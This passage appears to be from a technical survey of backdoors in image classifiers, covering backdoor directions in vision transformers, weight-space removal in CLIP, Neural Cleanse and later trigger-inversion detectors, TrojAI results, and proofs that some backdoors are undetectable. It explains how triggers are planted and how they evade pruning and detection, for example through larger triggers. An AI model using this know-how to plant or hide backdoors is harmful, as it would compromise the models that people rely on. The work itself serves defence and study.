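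Tajalli and colleagues also applied the weight-based measure to clean networks. On CIFAR-10, the most influential channel scored 6.1 in a clean ResNet-18 and between 6.3 and 6.6 in networks with BadNets, blended and warping backdoors at a 5% poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, the clean network scored 4.9, slightly more than the BadNets and blended ones. DFBA, the attack that edits one channel per layer, scored about 18 on both datasets. Its trigger-activated change on CIFAR-10 was 413, while the nine trained attacks ranged from 2 to 14. Both measures therefore easily detect a backdoor written directly into one channel per layer. A trained backdoor may still use a few channels more than others, as the pruning results suggest, but its largest weights can be similar to those of a clean network. Reese and colleagues similarly report that the signs of a trojan in weight statistics become statistically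 insignificant in large, complex models.

### A direction instead of a set of neurons

These channel measures for convolutional networks don't apply to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, which collects information from the whole image and is used to make the final prediction. In the standard model ViT-B/16, the patches are 16 pixels wide, each token has 768 numbers, and twelve blocks process the tokens in turn. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token instead of replacing it, so each token is a running total that every layer reads and updates.

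A feature in such a model can be a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many of the 768 numbers, rather than a single number. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether a backdoor is a direction. They adapted their method from a study of language models in which a single direction controlled whether the model refused a request.

They took a set of n images, made a triggered copy x_t of each image x, and recorded the activations of both at layer l. The backdoor direction at that layer is the average difference:

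r = (1/n) Σ (x_t − x)

They calculated the average difference, r, once for the class token alone and once for all tokens joined into one long vector. An average difference always exists, so finding r proves nothing by itself. It has to be tested by adding or removing r and observing the effect.

The first intervention, called steering, changes the activations while the model processes an image. Adding r to a clean image should activate the backdoor without a trigger, and subtracting r from a triggered image should restore the correct label. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on 33 publicly available ViT-B/16 models whose backdoors had an ASR of at least 90%. Adding the all-token direction sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. With the class token alone, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. The researchers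 didn't tune the steering strength, so these results may understate the direction's effect.

The second intervention removes the direction from the weights for good. Every matrix W that writes into the running total is replaced by

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r has length 1. For each column of W, the formula measures how much of the column points along r and subtracts that part. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) and a column (1, 2). The overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and 2.2 times r is (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting this from the column leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The new column is at right angles to r, since 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0, so the layer can no longer write anything along the backdoor direction. Everything it wrote in other directions stays the same.

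| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

The remaining 6.7% comes almost entirely from the blended attack on CIFAR-100. At a 5% poisoning rate, its ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, while the ASR of every other attack ended below 5%. Karayalçin and colleagues don't explain the exception. A blended trigger covers the whole image, so the model has to detect different details in different patches, but that is also true on CIFAR-10, where the removal worked.

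In some cases, the edited model recognised far fewer images of the target class, even though clean accuracy fell only slightly. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up only 1% of the test images, so a model can stop recognising a whole class and its overall accuracy will barely change. At a 5% poisoning rate, the model with the TrojanNN backdoor, whose trigger is an optimised patch, recognised 90% of genuine target-class images before the edit and none after it. For WaNet the share fell from 75% to 14%, and for SSBA, which hides a different faint noise pattern in each image, from 89% to 74%. Removing the direction from the TrojanNN model also removed its ability to output the target class, so we can learn little about the backdoor itself from its ASR of zero. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, with 10% of the images poisoned, the TrojanNN model still recognised 88% of the target class after the edit, compared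 with 92% before.

Some overlap of this kind is expected, because the model outputs the target class only if its last layers represent the triggered image much like an image of that class. A direction from a late layer may therefore represent little more than the target class, such as "deer". A direction that already works in the early or middle layers is better evidence of a separate trigger feature.

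### How the direction develops from layer to layer

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering at every layer, and the results differed between kinds of trigger. With triggers that are the same in every image, such as the BadNets patch or the blended picture, adding the all-token direction activated the backdoor from the earliest layers. In those layers the model has not yet moved the information between tokens, and each token holds its own piece of the trigger. Steering the class token alone did nothing in early layers, but then its effect rose sharply within two or three layers, presumably where the model gathers the pieces into a single signal.

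Warping, SSBA and BPP (which slightly reduces the number of colours in the image) change every part of an image a little, in ways that depend on the image, so a fixed all-token vector was less effective in the earliest layers for the warp and BPP. But the direction appeared in the class token earlier than for patches. The researchers' explanation is that each token can detect a faint, widespread change by itself, whereas a patch requires a detector that depends on position.

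The layer at which steering the class token began to work was quite consistent. For SSBA, it was layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets, at poisoning rates of both 5% and 10%. Two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed the same contrast between the patch and the warp on Tiny-ImageNet. So the type of trigger seems to influence where the backdoor signal forms, although the models were trained separately on different data.

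### Do adversarial perturbations follow the same direction?

If a backdoor direction is a weak point of the model, an attacker might find it with an ordinary adversarial attack, without knowing the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues changed clean images by up to 8/255 per pixel so that the model put them into any wrong class. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift in the class token and the backdoor direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the results at layer 7 of the CIFAR-100 models with a 10% poisoning rate.

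| Backdoor | Adversarial images that landed in the target class, of 3,200 | Average similarity for these | Average similarity for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 243 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.84 | 0.21 |

In the WaNet and BPP models, adversarial images that reached the target class took largely the same internal route as triggered images. In the BadNets model they did not, and their similarity to the backdoor direction rose only in the final layers, where any image assigned to the target class would show some. The perturbation budget may explain the difference, since a change of 8/255 can imitate the slight pixel changes of a warp but cannot produce a bright patch.

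The results also depend on the dataset. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, the similarity for WaNet was about 0.2 and varied widely between images. For SSBA, only 2 of 3,200 adversarial images reached the target class on CIFAR-100, but 2,224 did on Tiny-ImageNet, where their similarity to the backdoor direction at layer 7 was 0.80. Whether a small perturbation can reach the backdoor therefore depends on the trained model as well as the kind of trigger.

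Karayalçin and colleagues also attacked images that already carried the trigger. Depending on the model, 20% to 50% of these returned to their original class. Whether or not they did, the attack caused a shift in the later layers that pointed against the backdoor direction, often with a similarity below −0.5. To change the model's answer, the perturbation first had to undo the backdoor's effect, which fits earlier findings that triggered images need more optimisation steps than clean ones.

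All of these experiments require the trigger, because it is needed to make the triggered copies. Karayalçin and colleagues present the direction as a research tool, not a defence. They also tried looking for early layers that write unusually strongly towards one class, which requires only the weights. This method easily identified WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for SSBA and missed patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

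### Can clean and backdoor knowledge be separated in the weights?

A direction in feature space describes the activations, but the backdoor may also be separable in the weights from everything else the model has learned. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero et al., 2025) studies this in CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions. The paper treats all the weights of CLIP's image encoder as one long vector θ. Fine-tuning moves the weights from their pretrained values θ_pre to new ones, and the difference between the two is a direction in weight space that represents the new task.

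One experiment estimated the backdoor's direction in weight space by training the backdoored weights θ_b a little further on 2,000 triggered images with the target label, which produced weights θ_{b+t}. The further training strengthens the backdoor and should change little else, so the difference τ = θ_{b+t} − θ_b estimates the backdoor's direction. Subtracting a multiple of τ from the backdoored weights, θ_b − ατ, should then remove the backdoor, with α chosen on a validation set.

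The researchers tested the subtraction on CLIP models fine-tuned on data that was 3% poisoned, using three datasets and three triggers. On CIFAR-100 with a BadNets patch, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.96% to 0.02% and clean accuracy from 88.8% to 85.6%. In all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, the ASR fell to 2% or less, and the models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy.

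Abdelraheem and colleagues call two tasks disentangled if each task's direction changes the model's predictions only on that task's inputs. If the clean and trigger tasks are disentangled, a model with both the clean direction τ_c and the trigger direction τ_t, θ_pre + τ_c + τ_t, should behave like θ_pre + τ_c on clean images and like θ_pre + τ_t on triggered ones. The researchers found that the combined model's predictions rarely disagreed with those of the single-direction models over a wide range of scalings of the two directions.

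Agreement on clean images only repeats the finding that the repaired model stays accurate, because they defined the clean direction as whatever remained of the fine-tuning update after subtracting the trigger direction. Agreement on triggered images is new evidence. It shows that adding the trigger direction alone to a pretrained model is enough to reproduce the backdoor.

The trigger direction also carried over between models. Abdelraheem and colleagues extracted it from a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and subtracted it from one fine-tuned on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where the same kind of trigger led to a different target class. For the warp trigger, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.7% and clean accuracy hardly changed. For the blended trigger, the attack success rate fell to 5.1%, but clean accuracy also dropped, from 74.8% to 62.9%. The vector seems to represent how the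 model processes the trigger, at least partly independently of the target class. But both models began from the same pretrained CLIP, so this doesn't show that two networks trained from different random weights would share a trigger direction.

The separation was less clean in some other settings. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with similar pretraining, removing a patch backdoor on SUN397 left an attack success rate of 5.1% and reduced clean accuracy by about 9.5 points. Earlier work cited by Abdelraheem and colleagues found that this kind of separation becomes stronger as models and training sets grow. The separation may therefore not hold for a small ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the usual subject of the pruning studies.

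### In what sense the backdoor is localised

Pruning can fail to remove a backdoor that follows a single direction, because that direction can be spread over hundreds of neurons. The direction r = (0.6, 0.8) uses both of its coordinates, so deleting the first neuron leaves (0, 0.8), which is most of the signal. In a space with 768 coordinates, a direction could use all of them equally. Deleting 5% of the coordinates would then leave √0.95, or about 97%, of its length, while the formula for W_new would remove all of it. The trigger direction in CLIP is even more spread out, since subtracting it can change every weight in the image encoder.

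DFBA places its backdoor in a small set of neurons by design. Many backdoors trained into ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are also confined to a few neurons, and pruning about 5% of the network's neurons was enough to remove them. This isn't true of all backdoors. Pruning removed the warping backdoor on CIFAR-10 but not on the larger ImageNet subset, and Grond survived pruning in every test. Even if the attack success rate is low straight after pruning, the backdoor may still come back with further training.

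A backdoor also does not sit in one layer. The trigger's signal can depend on a small part of the network, such as the two neurons in the MNIST network or the few layers in which a transformer's class token picks up the trigger, but it still has to pass through every later layer to reach the output. Disabling the backdoor by blocking the signal at one point shows that the backdoor depends on that point, but not that the whole backdoor is located there.

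The best-supported claim is that a backdoor in a vision transformer acts mostly along one direction in feature space. Removing that direction worked against nearly every attack tested, but in some CIFAR-100 models it also reduced accuracy on the target class, so part of this evidence is weaker than the attack success rate suggests. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't test Grond or any other attack designed to leave no conspicuous neurons. They derived each direction from the attacker's planted trigger, so their results show how the model represents that trigger, but not whether an unrelated pattern could push images along the same direction.

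## How are backdoored classifiers detected?

Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to find the backdoor direction. Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually has only the model and some correctly labelled images, so a detector must work without knowing the trigger. Many detectors use trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign most images to one class. Others look for irregularities in the weights, and some examine each incoming image instead of the model.

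### Searching for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the inversion method on which most later ones build. The method relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. To make a clean CIFAR-10 model label every image as a deer, one might have to repaint a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor to the deer class with a 4-by-4 patch as its trigger, changing those 16 pixels is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore never larger than the trigger. If every other class needs a much larger change, the target class stands out.

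The method treats each class in turn as a possible target. For a class y_t, it searches for a pattern Δ, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask m, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Together they change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. If the mask value is 0.25, the pixel's brightness is 100 and the pattern's is 240, the new brightness is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 240 = 135.

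A program then adjusts m and Δ step by step, as in training but with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

L(f(x′), y_t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The loss L is high when the model doesn't assign the changed images to y_t. The sum of the mask values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces, and λ sets how much this size counts. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working, so the program keeps adjusting λ to make sure that more than 99% of the images still reach y_t. The result is one pattern and one mask size for each class.

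### Deciding whether a mask is unusually small

Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives masks of size 98, 102, 105, 95, 110, 90, 100, 104, 97 and 20. The last class looks suspicious. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual it is in four steps:

1. Find the median size. The two middle values are 98 and 100, so the median is 99.
2. Find each size's distance from the median. The distances are 1, 3, 6, 4, 11, 9, 1, 5, 2 and 79, and their own median is 4.5.
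3. Multiply this by 1.4826, which gives 6.67. For normally distributed sizes, the constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation.
4. Divide each distance by 6.67. The result is the anomaly index, which is 79 / 6.67 = 11.8 for the last class and at most 1.6 for the others.

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They use medians because a backdoored class would distort the mean. The ten sizes have a mean of 92.1 and a standard deviation of 24.6, so the mask of 20 would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

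The same test can flag a clean model, because one class may be easier to imitate than the others and so have a smaller mask. If the last mask has size 60 instead of 20, both medians stay the same and the index is 39 / 6.67 = 5.8. The test compares each mask with the spread of the others and ignores its absolute size, so it would flag any tenth mask smaller than about 86, even though the other nine range from 90 to 110.

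A clean model can also be flagged by chance. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would be more than two standard deviations below the mean, and about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one mask that small.

### What Neural Cleanse found and missed

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean counterpart of each. Four had BadNets backdoors, triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. One of these four recognised handwritten digits, one recognised German traffic signs and two recognised faces. The other two models were face recognisers from an earlier study, the Trojan Attack, whose designers had optimised the trigger to excite particular neurons.

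The target class had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored model, and no clean model reached 2. The test also flagged 23 untouched classes in a face recogniser trained to identify 1,283 people, and one untouched class in another. If the scores were normally distributed, about 29 of 1,283 classes would exceed the threshold by chance, so the 23 flags are not surprising.

An attacker can undermine the test by making the target class's mask less unusual. On the traffic-sign model, which takes 32 by 32 pixel images, the test failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because the target class then needed a mask as large as those of the clean classes. The test also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had their own triggers, since small masks were no longer rare. The search still recovered patterns that looked like the planted ones.

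A single search finds only one pattern per class. When Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions for the same class, one run exposed only one of them. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Even the ordinary search took 5.2 hours for the model that identifies 1,283 people, though stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, a full search could take 17 days.

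### Better searches

Comparing mask sizes also assumes that the search finds the smallest pattern for each class, which it often doesn't. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), traced this to multiplying the mask by the pattern (m · Δ). Where a mask value is close to zero, changing the pattern has almost no effect, so the search gets little information about which colour would work there and can settle on a poor solution. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly, and made the model classify 66% of planes as dogs. Tao and colleagues' search changed 39 pixels and raised that to 83%.

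Their method has no mask. Each colour value has two adjustable numbers, b_p for raising it and b_n for lowering it:

x′ = clip(x + 255 · s(b_p) − 255 · s(b_n)), where s(b) = ½ (tanh b + 1)

The function s rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends, and clip keeps the result within the valid brightness range. Each value therefore tends to end up either unchanged or changed by a large amount. A penalty on the total change keeps most pixels unchanged.

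The improvement mattered most for triggers that are not patches. Tao and colleagues applied the outlier test, with the usual threshold of 2, to the publicly available models with WaNet's warping backdoor.

| Dataset | Anomaly index, Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

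WaNet's warp has no small pattern to recover, but Tao and colleagues found that the models had also learned simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. These features are similar to the pixel-level side effects that Nguyen and Tran had tried to remove when they designed WaNet. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than the others because a clean model could reach 2.25 by chance.

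The gain was smaller for patch triggers. On 300 models from the TrojAI programme, an existing scanner already had an accuracy of nearly 90%, and replacing its search with the new one added about 2 percentage points.

A better search also finds smaller patterns in clean models. In one clean ImageNet model, changing 822 of about 50,000 pixels caused 70% of loggerhead turtle images to be classified as "kangaroo". The Neural Cleanse pattern changed about 27,000 pixels and reached 28%, and universal perturbations with a budget of 8/255 did worse than either. A small pattern is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering. The detector still depends on the target class having a much smaller pattern than the model's other classes.

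Other detectors search for triggers in feature space instead of among pixels. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) explains that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers spread over the whole image. FeatureRE therefore looks for a trigger whose effect on the network's activations is separable from that of ordinary images. UNICORN searches among both pixels and features, and BAN (2024) makes the feature-space search more efficient and more sensitive.

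The experiments on vision transformers suggest why searching for triggers in feature space could help. A warping trigger changes different pixels in each image, but in the later layers it shifts the images' features in largely the same direction. However, such a search has to assume that triggered images form a distinct group in feature space, and Adap-Patch and similar attacks are designed to prevent this.

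### Checking images instead of the model

A defender can also check each image before trusting the model's prediction. Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the trigger pattern they had recovered, and rejected any image that activated these neurons above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

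*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) presents TRIM, a method that works without a recovered trigger pattern and uses only the model's predictions. A segmentation program divides the image into regions. TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because it probably shows the main object or the background. It then paints over the remaining regions one at a time with plausible content and runs the classifier on each result. If the predicted class changes, TRIM marks the region as suspect. Finally, it paints over all suspect regions at once and uses the classifier's prediction for the resulting image.

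On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten classes from ImageNet, the ASR of four attacks fell from about 95% to 5%. A fifth barely worked even without a defence. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested more varied triggers:

| Trigger | Dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with TRIM | False positive rate |
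|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches | CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Several parts spread over the image | CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| A different pattern for each image | CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Meaningful image content (VSSC) | ImageNet-10 | 91.6% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Patterns that differ from image to image were the hardest to remove. TRIM stores the features of earlier suspected patterns to recognise them again, which doesn't help when the next image has a new pattern. TRIM can also miss both triggers in an image if each leads to the target class, because removing either one may leave the prediction unchanged.

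The main comparison used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, apparently including the "blended" one, so the low attack success rate of 6.1% for that attack doesn't show that TRIM can handle a faint picture mixed into the whole photograph. TRIM also doesn't settle whether a model has a backdoor, since painting over an ordinary object can change a prediction too.

### Detection from the weights alone

Most of the evidence on weight-based detection comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020, and expanded it in 2022 to include repair and more kinds of AI system. The programme dealt only with finished models, because organisations that get a model from others can rarely see how it was trained. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US standards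 institute NIST ran them on models that the teams had not seen.

The programme's main metric was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Weight-based detectors are classifiers that take models as inputs. One team calculated summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the mean and the spread, as well as singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trained a standard classifier on these statistics, using models known to be clean or trojaned. Reese and colleagues report that this detector had an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, language, reinforcement learning and object detection, and 0.75 and 0.72 in the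 other two. It also misjudged some models with high confidence, so its stated probabilities were unreliable.

A second team used an even simpler method to detect backdoored image classifiers. They put all of a model's weights into one list, selected the most informative ones and fitted a linear boundary between clean and trojaned models. The method reached an AUC of 0.99 in an image-recognition round, compared with 0.96 for the best other method. In a later object-detection round it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the best other method reached 0.93.

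A list of weights depends on the order of neurons in each layer, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections moves their weights to other places in the list but leaves the network's output unchanged. The team therefore also tried sorting the weights by size within each layer's arrays, which makes the order of the neurons irrelevant.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
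|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights improved detection for most models that started from random weights and worsened it for those that started from pre-trained ones. Models with a common starting point probably keep their neurons in the same positions, so backdoors change similar positions in each model. With random starting weights, the positions differ between models, but the distribution of weight values still contains a trace of the backdoor.

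Backdoors with different triggers may leave a similar trace in a model's weights. On 400 small networks that classified pictures of clothing, the sorted method needed only 20 training models to reach an AUC above 0.95. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 when it was trained on models with one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and tested on models with another, such as a watermark. But the experiment covered only two triggers and two small network designs, and the detector may have learned to recognise the effects of this particular poisoning procedure.

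Tajalli and colleagues found that the most influential channel of a ResNet-18 scored about the same with and without a trained backdoor, which seems to conflict with these results. But they looked at one measure in individual models, while a detector trained on hundreds of models can combine many differences that are each too small to notice. Someone who downloads a single classifier rarely has hundreds of comparable models, labeled as clean or backdoored, to train such a detector on.

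### How the two approaches compared in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger in later phases. Weight analysis was faster because a trained weight-based detector needs one quick calculation per model, while inversion runs a new optimisation on each. Weight analysis did best on smaller models for which the teams had reference sets.

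Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor needs fairly large changes to a few weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect and be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weights. Larger models also give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more models to train on. Reese and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the whole decline to better-hidden backdoors.

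Inversion requires more computation as the number of classes and the size of the network increase. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text triggers to search. Detectors also didn't transfer easily between fields, and adapting one from images to text took considerable work.

Combining weight analysis with candidate triggers can improve detection. One team's detector scored 0.68 on image classifiers when it used statistics of the weights. The score rose to 0.90 when the detector instead used gradients, which measure how the loss on images with candidate triggers would change if each weight changed. This hybrid failed in a harder object-detection round, with an AUC of 0.51, possibly because the candidate triggers didn't activate the backdoors.

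### What a positive result proves

A weight-based detector gives only a probability that somebody tampered with the model. Inversion also gives a pattern that anyone can test. All the patterns that Wang and colleagues recovered for the target classes had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97.5%, which proves that the models contain shortcuts to those classes. However, a recovered pattern need not be the planted one, as comparing their sizes (the sums of the mask values) shows.

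| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered pattern | Same place in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | 16 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
| Faces, 1,283 people (BadNets) | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Faces, 65 people (BadNets) | 576 | 171.1 | Yes |
| Faces, square trigger (Trojan Attack) | 3,481 | 311.2 | No |
| Faces, watermark trigger (Trojan Attack) | 3,598 | 574.2 | No |

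For the BadNets models, the search recovered something close to the planted square, with some pixels missing or in different colours. Wang and colleagues say this is because the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and because the penalty on mask size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered patterns looked different from the planted triggers and appeared elsewhere in the image.

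In these two models, the recovered pattern activated the neurons most relevant to the backdoor, though less strongly than the planted trigger did. In the digit model, the top 1% of these neurons had an average activation of 1.2 on clean images, 4.2 with the recovered pattern and 4.7 with the planted trigger. In the model with the square Trojan Attack trigger, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the recovered pattern's activation was only about half that of the planted trigger.

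Wang and colleagues confirmed that the overlap in that model was partial by pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. The two patterns therefore led to the same class through at least partly different neurons. A defender who assumes the recovered pattern describes the whole backdoor could wrongly conclude that pruning removed it.

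A positive result doesn't prove that an attacker planted a backdoor. Wang and colleagues argue that their false alarms are still useful, because a flagged class is easier to attack than the others whatever the reason. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to use a model, but it doesn't help to identify the cause, since patch tests in TrojAI also found exploitable weaknesses in clean models. Attributing a shortcut to an attacker requires some assumed difference between planted and natural shortcuts. Neural Cleanse relies on the assumption that planted ones are much smaller.

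### What a negative result proves

When a search finds no unusually small pattern, the model may still have a backdoor whose trigger is too large or too spread out for the method, or works only on certain classes. For example, Neural Cleanse missed the WaNet models, but the search by Tao and colleagues exposed them. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that better searches will eventually expose every backdoor.

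Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. For some simple types of model, the result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. In May 2026 Choudhary and colleagues proved a similar result for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, which hold if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

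A negative test can't establish that a model is clean. It can rule out the kinds of backdoor that the test reliably finds, but how much this lowers the overall risk depends on which attacks are likely. Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on their own backdoored models and on clean reference models. On average, the share of backdoored models that a detector flagged differed from the share of clean models it flagged by only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection.

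If 10% of the models on a website have a backdoor, and a detector flags 32% of these and 20% of the clean ones, then 8.6% of the models it doesn't flag still have a backdoor. If the detector instead flagged 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones, that share would fall to 1.2%.

The attack reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2% on a dataset of house numbers. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice this drop. For the vision transformers, the drop was less than 1.5 percentage points on all three datasets.

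Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They suggest looking for assurance outside the finished model, for example by requiring the trainer to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their attack on the simple models tampers only with those numbers.

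## Does a backdoored model respond only to the trigger that was planted?

The patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered from the two Trojan Attack models may be alternative triggers, which are patterns unlike the planted one that activate the same backdoor. If most backdoors have many alternative triggers, anyone who can search for patterns can use a backdoor that somebody else planted, and a defender who neutralises the planted trigger leaves the others working.

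A new pattern can also make the model predict the target class because it is an ordinary adversarial example, which can happen in clean models too. This explanation is easiest to rule out when the new patterns are small patches like the planted one.

### Many patches from one planted patch

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single 3-by-3 patch, then ran trigger inversion from different random starting points. The recovered patches differed greatly from run to run and formed a continuous set. Many had a higher attack success rate than the patch the model had trained on.

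To map this set, they trained a second network, a generator G, that turns random numbers z into patches. A patch of nine pixels with three colour values each is a list of 27 numbers. The generator's training minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · Î

Here F is the average probability that the backdoored model gives the target class to test images carrying the patch, and Î estimates how varied the generator's patches are. The first term falls to zero once F reaches the threshold β, so beyond that point training only pushes the generator to vary its patches. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9 gave successively smaller sets of patches, each mostly contained in the one before.

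There are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white patches of this size. Treating rotations, mirror images and colour inversions as the same patch leaves 51. Qiao and colleagues planted each of these in a separate ResNet-18. They poisoned 1% of the training images and pasted the patch at a random position. The planted patches had an average ASR of 98.7%, counting only images from outside the target class.

They then ran the generator on every model for all ten classes. The generated patches had an average ASR above 94.3% for the planted target class in every model. The average stayed below 5.8% for the other nine classes, which serve as a control because they had no planted trigger. If nine-pixel patches could exploit an ordinary weakness, the search should have succeeded for some of those classes too.

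Some of the patches looked quite different from the planted trigger. When the trigger was a checkerboard, the model also responded to the inverted checkerboard, with black and white swapped, and to some patterns partway between the two. The trigger's random positions may explain this. A checkerboard moved by one pixel looks like its inverse wherever the two overlap, so a network that has to recognise the patch anywhere may learn the alternating pattern instead of the exact pixels.

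The patches also seem to share much of their mechanism. When Qiao and colleagues retrained the models on a broad sample of generated patches with correct labels, the planted trigger's ASR fell to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case, compared with 2.4% after retraining on the planted trigger itself. Retraining on a single recovered patch was unreliable, and in the worst run the planted trigger still succeeded more than 51% of the time.

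The generator produced only 3-by-3 patches, because Qiao and colleagues set it to the trigger's size, and it pasted them the same way the attacker had. So the experiment shows how many patterns in the trigger's format activate the backdoor.

### Patterns of a different size, place or kind

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, studied two backdoored CLIP image encoders, both with the target class "mushroom". BadCLIP's trigger is a 16-by-16 patch in the bottom right corner, and BadVision's is a faint pattern over the whole image. For each of 256 photographs, they optimised a 32-by-32 patch in the centre and, separately, a faint change to the whole image. The optimisation pushed the encoder's representation of the photograph as far as possible from where it started, without using the trigger or the target class, so any drift towards "mushroom" had to come from the encoder.

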